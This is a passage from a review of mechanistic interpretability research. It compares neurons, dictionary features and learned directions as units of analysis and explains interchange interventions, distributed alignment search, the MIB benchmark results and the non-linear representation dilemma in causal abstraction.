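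Mueller and colleagues generally advise against starting with neurons in realistic models, partly because Marks and colleagues found that dictionary features gave more faithful circuits with fewer components than neurons did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) closed this gap on the subject–verb agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used, by using different neurons.

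An MLP expands the residual-stream vector into a longer hidden vector, applies a non-linear function to each hidden coordinate separately, and compresses the result into an output of the original size. Earlier comparisons used the output coordinates. Arora and colleagues used the hidden coordinates instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the non-linear function makes features more likely to line up with individual hidden coordinates, and that nothing comparable does this for output coordinates.

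They also replaced the averaged gradients used to score components with their method, RelP, which treats non-linear steps as linear around the current input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 hidden neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, matching the sparsity of dictionary features. They checked this on the original model with 40 held-out prompt pairs per task. The sentences were simple templates, and a small circuit may still be hard to understand.

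The survey obscures this distinction by calling both kinds of coordinate "neurons", though a footnote says that neurons in different places often encode different types of features. The result supports the survey's claim that the choice of unit determines what a study can find, but it weakens the survey's advice about which unit to choose.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests whether hidden neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are understandable. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks on each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. A model given a written description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages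 were random text, which makes the task easier.

How polysemantic a neuron appears depends partly on whether researchers look at what activates it or at what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" for both. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

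In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. This figure is much weaker evidence than Arora and colleagues' experiments.

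In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Hidden MLP neurons now look like a sensible first choice for explaining a behaviour, especially if the model has no good autoencoder. Supervised directions remain the better choice for detection when labels are available.

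### One task, three goals

Mueller and colleagues illustrate their advice with a model that answers multiple-choice questions. A company that wants to predict when the model will fail needs an explanation but may have no hypothesis about the mechanism. They suggest an unsupervised search for meaningful directions, which could reveal something unexpected. The explanation would have to hold on new kinds of prompts. In Munigety's experiments, the name features often kept responding to the same names when the prompts changed, but their effects on the answer fell substantially, so checking when a feature activates is not enough to show that the explanation still applies.

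If the company wants to correct particular wrong answers, "The Quest for the Right Mediator" recommends testing whole layers or blocks first and then using an editing method such as ROME or MEMIT. Finer units might work better, since AlphaEdit, which restricts where in an MLP layer an edit can act, outperformed both methods on several benchmarks.

A researcher might instead ask whether the model represents truthfulness as a separate concept. To test this hypothesis, the survey recommends training a probe on labelled examples. If the researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ only in truthfulness, they can get stronger evidence by searching for a subspace where intervening changes the answer as predicted.

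### Units that researchers have studied less

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week as seven directions arranged in a circle. If Monday is at 0°, Tuesday and Sunday lie at equal angles on either side of it. Measuring along Monday's direction gives both the same value, so a second dimension is needed to tell them apart. Mueller and colleagues suggest looking for such features by training autoencoders that learn groups of directions or by clustering dictionary features. Other features are nonlinear. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found recurrent networks that encode information in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction.

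Mueller and colleagues also propose studying regions that span several layers. A researcher could collect every component with a large effect on subject–verb agreement, treat them as a syntax region, and intervene on it while the model answers questions. If the answers barely changed, the model might be relying on memorised word associations instead of parsing the questions. But this result would need careful interpretation, because other components might compensate for the intervention, and answering a question may require different parts of syntax from choosing a verb form.

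Another option is to build models whose parts are easier to interpret. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts a set of named concepts and then uses them to reach its answer. Training could also encourage each neuron to represent one concept, but Mueller and colleagues expect this to require many more parameters or reduce performance. But Cammarata reports that changes to the architecture of InceptionV1, an image model, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without a larger model or different training data. It is unclear whether language models would respond in the same way.

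Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a recent Anthropic method for translating activations into text. One model describes an activation vector in words, and another reconstructs the vector from the description. The descriptions can be false, so researchers need to check them with other methods.

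## Testing a hypothesised mechanism and comparing methods

A researcher with a hypothesis about how a network performs a task can write it down as a small causal model. They then test whether changing a variable in that model affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching part of the network. If the two agree under every such change, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

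*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) illustrates this with addition. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry variable is 1, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we run the causal model on 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer becomes 32.

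The researcher then makes the same change in the network. While it processes 17 + 25, they replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with the values from 30 + 47. This is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network will now answer 32. This is a demanding test because 32 is the answer to neither sum. A patch that only damaged the network would be unlikely to produce 32, and a patch that copied over the whole second problem would produce 77.

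Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the two answers match:

accuracy = (pairs where the patched network and the patched causal model agree) / (all pairs tested)

A patch that does nothing will pass whenever both sums carry or neither does, because the causal model predicts no change. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues therefore draw half their pairs at random and build the other half so that the carry differs but the tens digits stay the same. For example, pairing 17 + 75 with 11 + 71 should change the answer from 92 to 82. On this mixture, a patch that does nothing would score about 25%, since it would pass on roughly half of the random pairs and none of the others. They also discard every pair that includes a sum the network gets wrong, so the score cannot help explain the network's mistakes.

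### Distributed alignment search

The carry may not sit in any particular neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it among weighted mixtures of neurons:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions, *k*, that the variable should occupy.
2. Run the network on both prompts and multiply each activation vector by a rotation matrix *R*, which starts out random.
3. In the rotated vector for the original prompt, replace the first *k* coordinates with those from the counterfactual prompt.
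4. Rotate the result back with *R*⁻¹ and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the answer with the causal model's prediction, and adjust *R* to make the predicted answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons, whose values are (2, 1) on the original prompt and (1, −2) on the counterfactual one. The carry lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and an unrelated quantity lies along (−0.8, 0.6). In coordinates along these directions, the two vectors are (2, −1) and (−1, −2). Replacing only the first coordinate of the original vector with its counterfactual value gives (−1, −1), and rotating back gives (0.2, −1.4). Both neurons have changed, but the unrelated quantity still has its original value of −1. Patching either neuron alone would have changed both quantities.

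Unlike a probe, DAS learns from what the network does after an intervention, so it is much less likely to pick out information that the network does not use. However, the researcher must also supply a causal model and pairs of prompts that ideally differ only in the variable of interest.

As Mueller and colleagues point out in the survey, a failed search does not show how the hypothesis is wrong. The network may not use the variable, may compute it at another layer or token, or may encode it non-linearly. The search may also have had too little training data.

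### A shared benchmark for circuits

According to the survey, most studies use their own evaluations and compare a new method only with others that use the same mediators. The survey calls for shared benchmarks and cites one that several of its authors had helped build, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating a given causal variable. Both tracks use four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The variable track adds questions about cities from the existing RAVEL benchmark. The four main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

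The circuit track builds on the faithfulness ratio from the previous section, written *f* here. A single value of *f* depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. MIB therefore asks each method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and computes two areas:

- circuit performance ratio = area under *f* (higher is better)
- circuit–model distance = area between *f* and 1 (lower is better)

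The performance ratio favours circuits that do well on the task, while the distance favours circuits that perform like the full network. GPT-2 small has heads that make the right name less likely in the IOI task, so a circuit without them can do better than the full network. If *f* rises from 1 to 1.2, the performance ratio improves, but the distance gets worse by the same amount. The distance is the better measure for understanding what the network does.

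Here are some of the distances that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues report:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

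Attribution with integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a path, did best overall. Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures the effects that attribution methods approximate. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. But attribution methods also score connections separately, so of the two reasons, only the shortage of examples could explain why an approximation beat the exact measurement, and nobody has yet tested that explanation.

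Small differences between these distances are weak evidence about how methods compare on small circuits. The area gives equal weight to equal ranges of size, so circuits with under 1% of the connections cover only about 1% of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% and everything from 2% upwards would have a distance of only about 0.015.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on MIB. Three teams entered the circuit track. One combined the scores of several methods, which gave the best performance ratios. Another resampled the training data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign, which gave especially good distances. No entry was best on both measures.

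### Do circuits describe a task?

A circuit can be faithful on average and still be a poor description of how the network performs a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ask whether the same units recur from one example to the next, and whether a task's circuit matters more for that task than for others. Across six tasks and five models, they selected the top-scoring 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

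When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, but ablating it lowered accuracy on its own task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

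The pattern reversed for hidden MLP neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit, but the shared neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit. Dictionary features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

This complicates the case for starting with neurons, though perhaps less than the 3.9% suggests. Ten per cent of the hidden neurons in these models is more than 22,000, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 to account for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. Most of the neurons in each example's circuit may have had tiny scores, and which of them were included could easily vary by chance. Reuse stayed low when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, but that is still over 2,000 neurons.

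Their comparison of search methods is more troubling because two methods found different circuits for the same task and model. Integrated gradients and RelP (the method Arora and colleagues used) found sets of heads and blocks with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical sets. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 on average. A circuit from one search therefore shouldn't be taken as *the* mechanism for a task.

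### Locating a given variable

For the multiple-choice tasks, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues hypothesise that a model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original question has options A, B, C and D, with the fourth correct, and the counterfactual question has options W, X, Y and Z, with the second correct. Swapping in the position variable from the counterfactual question should produce B, the second letter of the original question, while swapping in the letter variable should produce X. An intervention that changes both variables at once will fail one of these tests.

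They compared DAS with four other ways of choosing what to swap: the whole activation vector, a learned selection of neurons, a learned selection of principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and a learned selection of features from publicly available sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

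| Method | Answer position, ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | Answer letter, ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE features | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the highest average in each of these columns. But at the best layer for the answer letter, swapping the whole vector worked every time, and using selected neurons also worked better than DAS. With enough dimensions, a rotation could in principle isolate those same neurons, so in such cases DAS missed an available solution.

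No method found a convincing carry variable. DAS reached at most 65% in Llama-3.1, and every method was near chance in Gemma-2, which splits numbers into separate digits. These models may not add by carrying, or they may encode the carry non-linearly.

In MIB, SAE features did no better than neurons overall, and often did worse. This comparison tests how well they locate an already named variable when training data guides the selection. MIB doesn't test how well autoencoders reveal unexpected concepts. It also doesn't measure generality or selectivity, two of the survey's criteria, as the survey acknowledges.

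### Finding where a hypothesis holds

A score such as 65% could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to distinguish these cases. They link two prompts if swapping the variable between them gives the answer the hypothesis predicts in both directions, and then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new prompt belongs to.

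They tried this on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with prompts that list ten people and what each one did, followed by a question about one of them. They hypothesised that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. The hypothesis held for the first three positions and the last, but mostly failed for the six in between. A rule based on position alone picked out prompts on which the hypothesis was 90% accurate, and a classifier that used SAE features raised this to 98%.

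The method can also improve a hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(*a* and *b*) or *c*" and began with a causal model that contained only the final answer. DAS found a place in the network where this causal model was about 78% accurate. It worked mainly on inputs where "*a* and *b*" was false, so the answer equalled *c*. This suggested that "*a* and *b*" was a missing variable, and repeating the procedure recovered the rest of the structure. The procedure also ruled out a different formula, "(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*)", which outputs alone could not have ruled out because both formulas always give the same answers.

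High accuracy within a group does not always show that a method works. In a test on the languages spoken in different cities, overall accuracy was 14.3%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. If two cities share a language, swapping the language should change nothing, so a patch with no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the method had not isolated language in general.

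### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS assumes that a rotation can isolate the variable. Causal abstraction makes no such assumption, and some features seem to be non-linear, which is a reason to allow a more flexible map. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that the test becomes trivial with no limit on the map, because any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions.

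- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The carry example shows roughly why this works. Because activations differ for every input, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the vector for 17 + 25, compute the carry of 1, and store it in a separate coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate to 0, the reverse map can send the result to an activation vector that makes the network output 32. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The network passes the test even if it has never computed a carry, because the map computes it instead.

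The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues' experiments also included networks that could not. They tested Pythia language models on IOI, using an invertible neural network as the map and a hypothesised variable that recorded which of the two names was repeated. Untrained models, which could not do the task, reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

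Differences between layers also disappeared with non-linear maps. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, linear maps found the hypothesised variables much more easily in early layers than in the third, but non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in all three.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy on IOI was low. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check that takes little effort. MIB already does this for IOI, using a private test set with names that aren't in the training data.

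Restricting the map to rotations helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. As one would hope, the accuracy of linear maps in the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as the model learned the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the feature is linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, a problem researchers had already met with probes and never resolved.

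In an earlier dispute of this kind, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching a subspace can change the answer through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, which would create the illusion of having found the mechanism. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations. Méloux and colleagues showed separately that several different algorithms can align with the same network, so passing the test does not make an explanation unique. Li and colleagues, whose senior authors Thomas Icard and Atticus Geiger helped to develop causal abstraction, do not address Sutter's theorem. Their method can show where an alignment fails, but if a map is flexible enough to pass on every pair, there are no failures to diagnose.

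The only team in the variable track of the 2025 shared task added non-linear functions to DAS and beat the standard version on most of the variables it tried. For the variable representing a city's country in Llama-3.1, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues call for more controls to establish that these functions find variables in the model instead of learning them, and they report no test on untrained networks. Such a test would require changing MIB's rules, because the benchmark keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, and an untrained model would answer almost none correctly.

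Some details suggest that the gains may be real. The more flexible of the team's two methods, which used its extra layers only during training, did hardly any better than the simpler one. In Sutter's experiments, by contrast, accuracy on untrained networks depended on a complex map. The simpler method also failed to improve on DAS for the carry variable, averaging 53% against 54%, so it could not simply create whatever variable the researchers were looking for.
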